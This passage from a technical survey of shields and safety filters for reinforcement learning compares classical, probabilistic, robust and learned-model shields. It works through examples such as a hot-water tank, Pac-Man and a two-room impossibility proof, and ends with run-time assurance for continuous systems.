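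The amount of computation a shield requires does not depend on how complex the learner is or on parts of the environment that don't affect safety. Alshiekh and colleagues use this in a simulation of a car driving around a block. The shield receives only the signals of eight sensors, which show whether a wall is less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by 7.5 degrees, which gives a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so it has room to turn away after a warning. Computing this shield took two seconds. The tank's shield took less than one second, and a shield for a small maze with a moving opponent took less than seven. These are all small problems, however, so the times are little guide to how long larger ones would take.

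### Requirements about numbers

Linear temporal logic works with statements that are either true or false, so the tank's level had to be divided into whole litres. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extends shields to requirements that compare numbers directly. The "theory" is the set of mathematical rules for the numbers, such as integer arithmetic.

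In their running example, the environment supplies an integer x at each step and the controller outputs an integer y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must be at most x. Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. The second y must then be above 9 and at most 10, so it must be 10. If the controller outputs 11, the shield changes it to 10.

The choice of theory can determine whether a shield exists. If the second rule required y to be strictly less than x, no shield could handle this sequence in the integers, because no integer lies between 9 and 10. In the real numbers, 9.5 would work.

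There are infinitely many integers, so the backward loop cannot go through them one by one. Rodríguez and colleagues replace each comparison with a true-or-false variable and add a formula that records which combinations are possible. They also group the values of x by the options they leave the controller. In the example, the groups are 10 and above, exactly 9, and 8 and below. The result is an ordinary temporal-logic problem with finitely many states. While the system runs, the shield translates each pair of numbers into a combination of true-or-false values and checks whether the winning region permits it. If not, the shield picks a permitted combination, and a constraint solver finds a number that fits it.

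The combined system provably meets the requirement, no matter which controller proposes the numbers. The method applies if an algorithm can decide the truth of a certain class of formulas in the theory. Such an algorithm exists for integers with addition and comparison, but not if the formulas can also include products of variables.

Rodríguez and colleagues also offer a faster version that computes a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. It overrides any answer, even a safe one, that makes different comparisons true than the strategy's answer would. This version is just as correct but less permissive.

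Their logic compares numbers only within a single time step, so it cannot directly express that the water level is at most 2 litres higher than it was a second ago. The tank therefore still needs a separate model of how its level changes.

### Shields in standard learning software

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) says that few reinforcement learning researchers have used shields, because the available tools did not fit their software. Tempest, a program that computes shields for probabilistic environments, ran from the command line and produced a lookup table that users had to connect to their learning code themselves. The paper's new library, tempestpy, makes Tempest available in Python and connects it to Gymnasium, a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments.

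The user supplies a model and a safety property. Before training starts, the library computes the risk of every action in every state, which is the probability of eventually violating the property if the learner takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield permits only actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold the user sets. For a requirement without a time limit, a threshold of zero permits the same actions as the winning region. The library can also treat parts of the environment as opponents, as in the tank game. Pranger and Könighofer added algorithms that compute the risks reliably in this case.

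The shield can be preemptive or post-posed. A preemptive shield requires a learning algorithm that can accept a list of permitted actions, while a post-posed shield works with any algorithm but may distort what the learner infers from its rewards. If no action meets the threshold, the preemptive shield permits the least risky ones, so the learner can continue from a state outside the winning region, but without the guarantee.

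Here, the assumption about correct sensing applies to a function that the user has to write, which translates each observation from the simulator into a state of the model. The guarantee depends on that function being correct.

To spare users this work while they learn the method, Pranger and Könighofer provide Minigrid Safe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles, unreliable controls and other moving agents. The software generates the model from the environment's own definition, so the model matches the environment. A real tank has no such definition, so engineers have to build the model from measurements and knowledge of the equipment. Tempest also stores every state of a model individually, so it can handle only small models. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add methods that represent many states at once.

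## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

A classical shield is impossible for the hot-water tank if its valve may jam open, and many real systems have similar faults. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming sensors and actuators never fail is too optimistic, while assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They suggest giving each fault a probability and keeping the chance of a violation low.

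Even where zero risk is possible, requiring it can leave a learner with very few actions to choose from. Heck and colleagues tested a classical shield on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2 per cent of the choices proposed by an agent that had learned from reward alone.

### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, describe a shield that judges actions by their relative risk. The measure of risk is the same as in the software library tempestpy: the chance of a violation if the learner behaves as safely as possible after the action. A model checker, a program that analyses such models exhaustively, computes it for each action. If r(a) is the risk of action a, and r* is the risk of the safest action in the same state, the shield permits a when

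δ · r(a) ≤ r*.

The parameter δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, at δ = 0.5 it also permits actions up to twice as risky, and at δ = 0 it permits everything. A fixed limit on risk, though simpler, could leave the learner with no permitted action in some states. For example, a 1 per cent limit blocks every action in a state where each has a risk of at least 5 per cent.

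The ratio gives odd results at the extremes. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is 0. If the safest action has a risk of 40 per cent, δ = 0.5 permits an action with a risk of 80 per cent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead requires an action's probability of avoiding harm to be at least λ times that of the safest action. With λ = 0.99, the shield permits a risk of up to 1 per cent when the safest action has none, and up to 40.6 per cent when the safest action has a risk of 40 per cent.

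Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observation and computed each risk over the next ten steps only. Over an unlimited future, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the player does, and errors in the estimated model accumulate as the horizon grows.

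In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the win rate over 300 training episodes from 4 to 84 per cent. The win rate rose from 4 to 40 per cent with two ghosts in a larger maze, and from 1 to 7 per cent with three ghosts. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the win rate was zero with or without the shield, although the shield improved the average score from −129 to 340. The shield's ten-step lookahead was too short to stop the ghosts from encircling the player.

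These are large improvements, but they don't guarantee anything about a whole game. Even in the smallest maze, the shielded player lost 16 per cent of the time.

### Why a limit on each step does not bound the whole run

The definition of risk assumes that the learner will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards. But the learner may take another risky action at the next step, and the shield again evaluates that action as if it were the last risky one. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can therefore lead to a violation with high probability.

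Suppose that at every step a robot can move fast, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, or slowly, with none. A shield that allows 0.1 per cent of additional risk per step lets the robot move fast every time. The risk accumulates, as it does over the tank's daily episodes. Even though the shield works as designed at every step, the probability of at least one collision is about 1 per cent after 10 steps, 9.5 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. The fixed threshold in tempestpy has the same weakness.

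A shield with a memory can sometimes avoid this. Könighofer and colleagues describe a chain of four steps. At each step, action A is harmless and action B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The total probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed 0.1, so a policy may take B only once. A shield that doesn't record past actions permits B every time, because the risk from that step onward would be only 0.1 if the agent then took A at every later step. A policy that takes B at all four steps therefore fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. A shield that records whether the agent has taken B can block it the second time.

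The total risk of a policy can be written as a sum. Let V be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from the start. Let eₖ be the extra risk at step k, meaning the risk of the chosen action minus the risk of the safest one. Then

probability of failure = V + the expected value of (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + …).

A per-step shield limits the size of each term but not the number of terms. If a run lasts at most T steps, limiting each term to ε gives a bound of V + Tε for the whole run. To keep the robot's collision probability below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.001 per cent. The robot could then never move fast, although moving fast ten times in the whole run would stay within the bound.

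Jansen and colleagues consider a stricter definition of risk, which assumes the worst possible choices after the current action instead of the best. They point out that a shield with a fixed limit on this kind of risk could leave some states with no permitted action, or restrict the learner too much.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues ask how good a probabilistic shield can be if it can use the entire history of the run. Their shield receives that history and the policy's next proposed choice, and returns the choice to execute. A choice can be random, such as picking either of two actions with equal probability. The probability of ever reaching a bad state must be at most ν.

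Strong safety requires every policy to meet this limit after the shield's corrections. Strong permissiveness requires that the shield never change the choices of a policy that already meets the limit.

When the threshold ν is 0, a classical shield meets both requirements. Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can meet both.

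Take ν = 0.5. The five states are a start, a left room, a right room, a goal and a failure state. From the start, the only action leads to the left or the right room with equal probability. In each room, a careful action leads to the goal and a reckless action leads to failure, both with certainty. There are four deterministic policies:

| In the left room | In the right room | Probability of failure | Safe at ν = 0.5? |
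|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

A strongly permissive shield has to permit the reckless action in the left room, because the agent's policy may be reckless only in that room, which is safe. For the same reason, it has to permit the reckless action in the right room. But then a policy that is reckless in both rooms also passes unchanged, and that policy fails with certainty, so the shield is not strongly safe.

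A shield observes only the path the agent takes, but the probability of failure depends on all the paths it could take. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. A longer memory doesn't help, because the agent never visits the right room in that run. A checker that inspected the whole policy in advance could add up the risks of both rooms, but it would be verifying one particular policy, and a shield has to work for any policy.

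The example also works for other thresholds if the first step has different probabilities. For ν = 0.01, the first step can lead straight to failure with probability 0.005, to each room with probability 0.005, and to the goal otherwise. A policy that is reckless in one room then fails with probability exactly 0.01, and one that is reckless in both fails with probability 0.015.

The excess is small here but can be much larger in models with more branches. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and the first step leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability. A policy that is reckless in only one room fails with probability 0.01, which is within the threshold, so a strongly permissive shield has to accept the reckless action in every room. The shield then also allows a policy that is reckless in every room, which is certain to fail.

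### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep one of them and weaken the other.

Their optimistic shield works on the assumption that the policy behaves as safely as possible on every path other than the observed one. It adds up the extra risks along the observed path, multiplying each by the probability of reaching that point. It permits the policy's choices as long as the total is at most ν − V, and otherwise substitutes the safest actions. In the left room, the reckless action has an extra risk of 1 and the probability of reaching the room is 0.5, so the total is 0.5 and the shield permits the action. It permits the reckless action in the right room by the same calculation.

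The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe. Weak safety means that the choices executed on any one path could belong to some safe policy, and even a policy that is reckless in all 100 rooms meets this condition.

The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption, that the policy behaves as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the highest failure probability any policy could have, which is 1 in the two-room example, and subtracts the reduction that the observed choices guarantee. Being careful in the left room lowers the worst case to 0.5, so the shield permits it. Being reckless there leaves the worst case at 1, so the shield blocks it. It treats the right room the same way. The result is strongly safe, but the failure probability is 0 when the threshold allows 0.5. This shield is only weakly permissive, meaning it changes a choice only if the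 choices so far could belong to some unsafe policy.

The shields of Jansen and colleagues don't always meet even the weak requirements. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, the safest first action has a risk of 10 per cent and another has a risk of 15 per cent. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits the riskier action, and if the policy takes it, the total risk stays above 10 per cent however cautious the later actions are.

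What Heck and colleagues call saturated shields lie between the optimistic and pessimistic shields. A saturated shield is strongly safe, but would not be if it permitted any further policy. In the two-room example, one saturated shield permits recklessness only on the left, and another permits it only on the right. A third permits the reckless action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right, so the worst case is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Each of the three permits policies that the others block, so none is more permissive than the others, and a designer has to decide where to allow the risk.

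### Admitting choices one at a time

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but the proof gives no general method for computing one. They approach one step by step, using recorded choices. Each record consists of a history and the choice that an agent proposed after it. The procedure is:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next record and add its choice to the shield provisionally, along with the earlier choices that lead up to it.
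3. Compute the failure probability of the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 2.

The computation in step 3 works backwards from the ends of the recorded histories. It starts with the lowest achievable risk at each end, because the shield permits only the safest actions from there. At each earlier point, it uses the risk of the riskiest permitted choice, averaged over the states that may follow.

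If the first record contains the reckless action in the left room, the worst-case risk rises from 0 to 0.5 and the shield keeps the action. A second record with the reckless action in the right room would raise the worst-case risk to 1, so the procedure discards it. If the records came in the reverse order, the shield would permit the reckless action in the right room instead. Every shield the procedure produces is strongly safe, but allowing an unimportant choice early can leave too little acceptable risk for a more valuable one later.

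An offline shield uses records from an existing log, whereas an online shield starts with none and learns from the agent's proposals while protecting the agent. The online shield blocks a new risky choice the first time and, if the check succeeds, permits it from the next episode on.

The shield must wait until the next episode to update. Suppose it could update mid-episode. When an agent in the left room proposes the reckless action, the worst-case failure probability is 0.5, so the shield permits the action at once. The same would happen if the agent had arrived in the right room. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the agent's path determines which one applies, so the reckless policy again fails with certainty.

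*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (2015) had already used a worst-case check, in which a constraint solver looks for a set of permitted actions such that even the riskiest policy it allows stays below the threshold. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, the published version of their earlier paper, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) explain that finding such sets takes more computation than model checking. They also note that one would need several sets, because no maximally permissive set exists for probabilistic guarantees. The theorem of Heck and colleagues explains why no such set exists.

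### What the shields did in tests

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four tasks: the grid with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a power-management problem in which a device has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. Each task had three agents. The greedy agent ignored safety, the timid agent had learned from rewards that favoured safe choices, and the third acted at random. They tested each agent at three thresholds, which gave 36 combinations across the four tasks.

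In every task, some policy had no risk, so the ratio rule of Jansen and colleagues blocked every risky choice and behaved like a classical shield. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which at each step limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk instead of their ratio.

The table gives the greedy agent's results in the power-management task. Without a shield, the agent fails with probability 0.479. Each cell gives the failure probability, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over the first 50 steps.

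| Threshold | Classical | Additive per-step | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79.0% | 0.010; 79.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.000; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 83.9% | 0.050; 84.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.000; 77.1% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87.0% | 0.097; 90.8% |

The additive shield made no difference in this task. None of the agent's choices was risky enough by itself to exceed the per-step limit, yet together they led to failure almost half the time. This failure rate is 48 times the probability permitted at the strictest threshold. The additive shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations.

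The online figures come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while a model checker computed the figures for the other three shields. The simulations probably miss failures after step 50, because the same kind of simulation gave a failure probability of only about 0.16 under the optimistic shield, which allowed all of the greedy agent's choices in this task. The offline figures are therefore the better comparison with 0.479, and the case for the online shield's safety depends on its proof.

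The freedom the new shields add varies widely. In the grid with the pit, at a threshold of 0.1, the online shield allowed 20 per cent of the greedy agent's choices, compared with 2 per cent for the classical shield. At 0.2, the online shield allowed 94 per cent. With the random agent in the smaller drone task, it allowed 72 per cent at every threshold, the same as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield was hardly ever more permissive than the classical one.

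Strong safety also left the agent fewer choices. With the greedy agent in the larger drone task and a threshold of 0.2, the online shield allowed only 73 per cent of choices, while the additive shield allowed 92 per cent. The additive shield happened to stay within the threshold, at 0.139, but its rule gives no way to tell in advance whether it will do so for a given agent.

The constructed shields need more computation than a classical shield, though the amount was manageable in these tasks. In power management, the simulator handled about 2,900 choices per second with a classical shield, 2,300 with the offline shield and 1,600 with the online one. The largest slowdown was in the smaller drone task, from 2,700 to 700. The classical shield added at most about 11 megabytes of memory, while the online shield added between 72 and 432. The online shield also slows down as episodes get longer,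 because it stores longer histories. In the smaller drone task, its speed fell from 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

Heck and colleagues also tried a memoryless offline shield, which decides from the current state alone. In power management at a threshold of 0.2, it allowed 92 per cent of the greedy agent's choices and added only 27 megabytes, against 391 for the ordinary offline shield. But in the grid with the pit, at a threshold of 0.1, it allowed no more than the classical shield's 2 per cent, so whether a shield needs to take past states into account depends on the task.

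### When a local check is enough

A policy has zero probability of failure exactly when none of its possible runs fails after finitely many steps. A classical shield can therefore guarantee that the whole policy is safe using local checks that consider each run separately. When the shield allows a small positive probability of failure, the limit applies to the total across all runs, so a choice that is acceptable when one run is considered alone may be unacceptable because of what the policy does on another.

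A shield can still enforce a positive threshold on the probability of failure one step at a time, but someone first has to divide the allowed probability among the branches and check that the overall worst case stays within the threshold. The global guarantee comes from that calculation. Any such division blocks some safe policies, and which ones it blocks depends on how the probability is divided.

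The calculation also relies on correct probabilities. If a fault has a modelled probability of 0.1 per cent but occurs 0.2 per cent of the time, a classical shield remains valid. But a probabilistic shield that has used its full failure allowance on that fault would let the system fail about twice as often as the threshold permits.

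## Shields built on a learned or incomplete model

Engineers often use reinforcement learning because they cannot describe the environment well enough to design a controller by hand. A shield needs such a description, at least of everything that affects safety.

An agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot be certain that its first action is safe. Suppose it must press one of two buttons. In one possible environment, only the left button causes a failure, and in another, only the right one does. The agent has the same information in both before its first press, so it must press the left button with the same probability, q, in both. It therefore fails with probability q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of these is 50 per cent or more. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the agent has no data to learn from yet.

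Prior knowledge, such as bounds on the dynamics, helps by ruling out some possible environments. If the supply pipe is too narrow to add more than 5 litres per second to the hot-water tank, a shield can let the learner open the valve at tank levels up to 84, because three seconds of inflow then add at most 15 litres. The true maximum of 2 litres per second would allow opening it at levels up to 93, so the loose bound restricts the learner more than necessary but is still safe.

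Operators may also know a region in which the tank has always run without trouble, say between 20 and 50 litres, and let the learner start there. To leave that region safely, the learner needs an assumption about how conditions outside it resemble those inside. Operators may also have a trusted backup policy, such as shutting the valve and leaving it shut. A backup policy works only from some states, so the learner still has to determine whether its next action leads to one of them.

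### Gaussian processes and the smoothness assumption

Much of the earlier work on safe learning used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that predict a function's value at new points from measurements elsewhere. Each prediction has a margin of uncertainty, which widens with distance from the data.

*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts, 2017) uses a Gaussian process model to predict how a physical system moves. For each candidate policy, the model predicts a normal distribution over the state at every step. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities that the state is safe at each step to estimate the probability that the whole run is safe. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm does not try the policy on the real system, but gives safety more weight and searches again.

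SafeOpt and similar methods apply the Gaussian process to the controller's settings instead of the system's motion. They avoid settings with a high risk of performing below a threshold. Polymenakos and colleagues note that this approach generally requires simple controllers with very few parameters.

Both approaches assume that the unknown function is smooth, to a degree that the designers choose or estimate from the same data. Measurements can contradict this assumption but cannot confirm it. Suppose engineers measure the tank's inflow at levels 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and always find about 1.5 litres per second. The model will then predict about 1.5 at level 95, with little uncertainty. If a worn part makes the valve surge at that level, the prediction will be wrong, and none of the measurements will show it.

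### Intervals instead of estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each unknown transition probability with an interval estimated from samples. The shield then treats a policy as safe only if it meets the limit on failure under the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.

The warehouse robot example shows the effect on reward. The robot earns 10 per episode by driving fast, with a 3 per cent risk of a crash, or 4 by driving slowly, with no risk. The crash risk must not exceed 1 per cent per episode. Suppose the engineers know that slow driving is safe but have to estimate the risk of fast driving from test runs. The table uses the same type of interval as the paper, at 95 per cent confidence, and assumes that the number of crashes in the tests is typical.

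| Test runs | Crashes | Upper end of the interval | Share of fast driving permitted | Expected reward | True crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30.8% | 3.2% | 4.19 | 0.10% |
| 100 | 3 | 8.5% | 11.7% | 4.70 | 0.35% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 4.3% | 23.5% | 5.41 | 0.71% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.4% | 29.8% | 5.79 | 0.89% |
| Exact knowledge | – | 3.0% | 33.3% | 6.00 | 1.00% |

The reward recovers as the interval narrows, quickly at first and then slowly. After ten runs, a shield that treated the observed crash rate as exact would allow a higher reward, but it would often be unsafe. Ten runs contain no crash 74 per cent of the time. The estimated risk is then zero, so the shield would let the robot drive fast in every episode, and the crash probability would be three times the permitted level.

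If slow driving were also untested, ten runs would not be enough for any shield, because the interval for slow driving would also extend to 31 per cent and no policy could meet the limit. It would take 368 slow runs without a crash to bring the upper end below 1 per cent.

Samples alone can never show that an unseen transition has zero probability, so a hard guarantee needs a further assumption. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either that the designers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 5 per cent, 72 identical outcomes are enough to rule out any other outcome with 97.5 per cent confidence. If it is 0.1 per cent, about 3,700 are needed. The designers have to assume the minimum because they cannot determine it from the data.

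A realistic model has many intervals, and the guarantee requires all of them to contain the true probabilities. Each interval therefore needs a higher confidence level, but this takes only moderately more data. With 1,000 intervals and 95 per cent confidence overall, showing that the crash risk of slow driving is below 1 per cent takes 1,055 runs without a crash, just under three times as many as before.

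The shield also tracks a budget, the failure probability that the policy is still allowed. At each step, the learner assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed what is left. In the example with a left and a right room and a limit of 0.5, a learner that takes risks only in the left room can assign that room a budget of 1 and the right room 0. If the samples show only that the left room's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, the learner can assign that room at most 5/6, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

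The learner makes this declaration in advance, so the impossibility result for shields that observe only the agent's path does not apply. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts is safe in the interval model. They also prove that, under mild conditions and with exact worst-case risks, the best accepted policy earns at least as much reward as any safe policy in that model.

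As with other guarantees based on a learned model, the confidence level applies to the model, not to each run. At 95 per cent confidence, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that some interval does not contain the true value, and the crash limit may then fail for every robot using that shield.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a data-buffer task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man. With few samples, sometimes no shield existed. When one did, it met the safety requirement, and as the samples increased, its reward approached that of a shield with full knowledge. Shields based on point estimates frequently failed the requirement at small and moderate sample sizes.

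The experiments are weak evidence that the shield meets the strictest requirement, a 99 per cent chance of safety in one version of the bomb grid. Each safety estimate comes from 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would show only that the risk is below about 6 per cent, so the case for the shield's safety depends on the theorem.

The samples came from a simulator that can run any action from any state, including dangerous ones. In Pac-Man, the safety model leaves out the coins, so it has only 4,624 states, but taking 20,000 samples per state and action would still require about 92 million samples for each of Pac-Man's possible moves. If the simulator differs from the real system, the intervals apply only to the simulator.

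### A backup policy and a limit for every step

*RECREG* simultaneously trains a task policy to maximise reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation. When the task policy proposes an action, the shield estimates the risk of taking it and following the backup policy from then on. If that risk is below the limit for that step, the system executes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

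The risks of single steps accumulate, so the per-step limits must sum to at most the total permitted risk ε. In an episode of T steps, each limit can be ε/T. For runs of unlimited length, the limit at step t can be 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), counting from t = 0. With ε = 1 per cent, that limit is 0.61 per cent at the first step and 0.006 per cent at the tenth.

The central theorem states that the total risk is at most ε if the per-step limits add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. But the proof leaves out the risk the backup policy takes when it acts, so the total can exceed ε. Suppose ε is 1 per cent over ten steps, so the limit is 0.1 per cent per step. At the first step, every action has a 0.9 per cent chance of failure, and the backup policy has no risk after that. The shield rejects the task policy's action, and the backup policy takes the 0.9 per cent risk.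 At each of the other nine steps, the task policy picks an action with a 0.09 per cent risk, which the shield accepts. The total risk is 1.7 per cent, although the conditions of the theorem hold.

The correct bound is the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of the limits, which is always below 2ε. A designer can restore the intended guarantee by subtracting that starting risk from ε and dividing only the remainder among the steps.

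The three modes differ in how they estimate an action's risk. If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker computes the risks before training, and the corrected bound applies from the first step.

If the probabilities are unknown, the learner can estimate them by counting transitions and then compute the risk over the next H steps. This mode assumes that an action whose risk is over the limit already exceeds it within those H steps. It also requires enough visits to every pair of a state and an action, in proportion to

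(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|S||A|/δ),

where ε′ is the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the chance that the estimates are wrong. For 225 states, five actions, H = 30, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 20 billion visits per pair, leaving aside a constant factor. The guarantee doesn't cover the training that produces those visits.

The third mode learns the risks from experience, without a model of the transitions. Its theorem guarantees that the estimates and the policy become correct in the limit if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous actions that the shield is supposed to block.

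### Results with tables and with neural networks

One version of the method, for small problems, stores a separate value for every state and action, and another uses neural networks. The table shows results from the small problems. Each cell gives the share of safe episodes, followed by the average return.

| Task | Required safety | Known probabilities | Estimated probabilities | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
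| Data buffer | 96% | 95.1%; −21.4 | 98.5%; −22.9 | 96.1%; −21.7 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 |
| Grid with bombs | 99% | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.6%; 23.2 | 97.9%; 26.5 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%; 1.00 | 98.4%; 0.06 | 89.4%; 0.91 |

The effect of not knowing the model is clearest in Pac-Man. With estimated probabilities, the agent nearly met the safety limit but collected almost no reward. Without a model, it earned a good reward, but its violation rate was about ten times the limit. With known probabilities, the agent fell short only in the data-buffer task, by an amount within the measurement error.

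In *RECREG*, both learned modes met the constraint on average in all four tasks with a threshold of 95 or 96 per cent, but in only one of the five with a threshold of 99 per cent. These results are less favourable than the paper's claim that the learned modes satisfied the constraint in almost all cases, though some of the misses are small enough to be chance.

With known probabilities, the method also achieved higher returns in all four tasks than an earlier shield that, like the robust shield, divides a budget among the next states. In the bomb grid, its return was 26.3, compared with 19.0 for the earlier shield. Dividing a budget can in theory preserve the best safe policy, but it gives the learner many more choices to optimise.

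The neural-network version learns to predict the environment from images and simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps to estimate each proposed action's risk. It uses a constant risk limit of 1 per cent per step. In simulated driving tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, these limits add up to 1,000 per cent, so they give no useful bound on the total risk.

Even so, adding the shield to the same learning algorithm cut the violation rate in the three driving tasks from 5.6 to 0.5 per cent, from 18.8 to 2.1 per cent and from 8.4 to 0.4 per cent. The return fell too, from 22.2 to 17.3 in the first task and by more than half in the other two. In a submarine game where the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, the shield cut the violation rate by 86 per cent with no loss of return. An earlier shield based on the same kind of network performed about as well in all these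 tests.

### Which dangerous actions the learner has to try

A learner without a model finds out that an action is dangerous by taking it. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) work out how many dangerous actions such a learner has to try when a fixed controller's unsafe commands are replaced by the nearest permitted ones.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from 0 to 10, and in some state only those up to 6 are safe. If the controller outputs 7, the right correction is 6, the nearest safe command. A learned constraint must then permit 6 and exclude the unsafe commands that are at least as close to 7, which are those above 6 and up to 8. Wrongly permitting 9 has no effect, because 6 is closer to 7. If the controller outputs 4, the constraint only has to permit 4.

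Massiani and colleagues prove that a constraint that permits the right corrections produces the same behaviour as perfect knowledge of the safe commands if and only if it excludes every command in what they call the critical set. The learner therefore doesn't need to explore the other dangerous commands.

In a simulation of a simple hovering vehicle, the learner needed 196 samples over 20 episodes. Its final corrections were on average within 2 per cent of the best ones, although the learned constraint excluded 43 per cent of the safe combinations of state and command. The vehicle still failed four times during learning.

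The result also depends on the controller staying the same. If further training changes the controller's output from 7 to 9, the mistake that was harmless before allows a dangerous command through. A shield computed from a sound model doesn't have this weakness, because its proof covers every policy.

### One proof for every parameter value

Sometimes the designers know the form of the dynamics but not the value of one parameter. They can then prove in advance that a shield is safe for every possible value, and let it adapt to measurements during use.

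Suppose a shield controls a 100-litre tank that fills through a valve. The valve opens for exactly three seconds at a time, and the tank drains only while the valve is shut. Water flows in at a fixed but unknown rate of r litres per second, where r is at most 10. Opening the valve is safe whenever the level is below 100 − 3r, and this proof works for any r. If the gauge is accurate to within half a litre, the shield must at first use the highest possible rate and permit opening only at readings below 69.5 litres.

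Suppose the valve opens at a reading of 20 and the gauge then shows 26. The true rise was between 5 and 7 litres, so the next opening can add at most 7. The shield can now permit opening at any reading below 92.5. The first opening would have been safe even if it had added 10 litres, and the guarantee remains hard throughout.

This works because the rate is constant and the gauge's error has a strict bound. If the error were random, with no strict bound, the new threshold would hold only with some level of confidence. If the water pressure rises at night, the formula is still correct but the measured rate is out of date.

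### When the agent cannot observe the whole state

*RECREG* attributes to Carr and colleagues (2023) the result that a shield can also guarantee safety for an agent that observes only part of the state, provided the designers know which transitions are possible. As with a classical shield, they do not need to know the probabilities of those transitions. The shield can track every state the system might be in and permit an action only if it is safe in all of them.

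Suppose the hot-water tank's gauge has failed and only a float switch at 80 litres still works. The valve has been open long enough that it is allowed to shut at any time, and each second adds between 0 and 2 litres. When the switch trips, the level must be 80 or 81, because it was at most 79 a second earlier. The valve can stay open for nine more seconds, after which the level may have reached 99. The valve must then shut, even if the true level is still 80.

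The calculation can become large because the shield has to work with sets of states instead of single states. A hundred levels have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. In this tank the possible levels always form an unbroken range, which leaves only 5,050 sets, but most systems are not so simple. The neural-network version of *RECREG* also works from images that show only part of the state. Its network summarises past images without listing every possible state, so the summary can leave out a state in which the proposed action is dangerous.

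## Safety filters for continuous physical systems

A car's position, speed and braking force vary continuously, so a shield that lists states one by one would have to divide each into steps, as the water-tank shield did with litres. Control engineers more often use safety filters, which correct a continuous command, such as an acceleration, before the machine executes it.

### A trusted controller in reserve

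The Simplex architecture lets engineers use a controller they cannot verify by pairing it with a second one that is simple enough to trust, and a switch between the two. The unverified controller runs as long as the trusted one could still take over safely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Feron and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider family of such designs, in which the unverified controller may also be a human operator.

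A safety filter has to intervene while failure can still be avoided. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall and can brake at up to 5 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. If the wall is only 5 metres away at that speed, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that is not itself a failure, from a safe set, which contains only states from which the system can avoid failure for ever.

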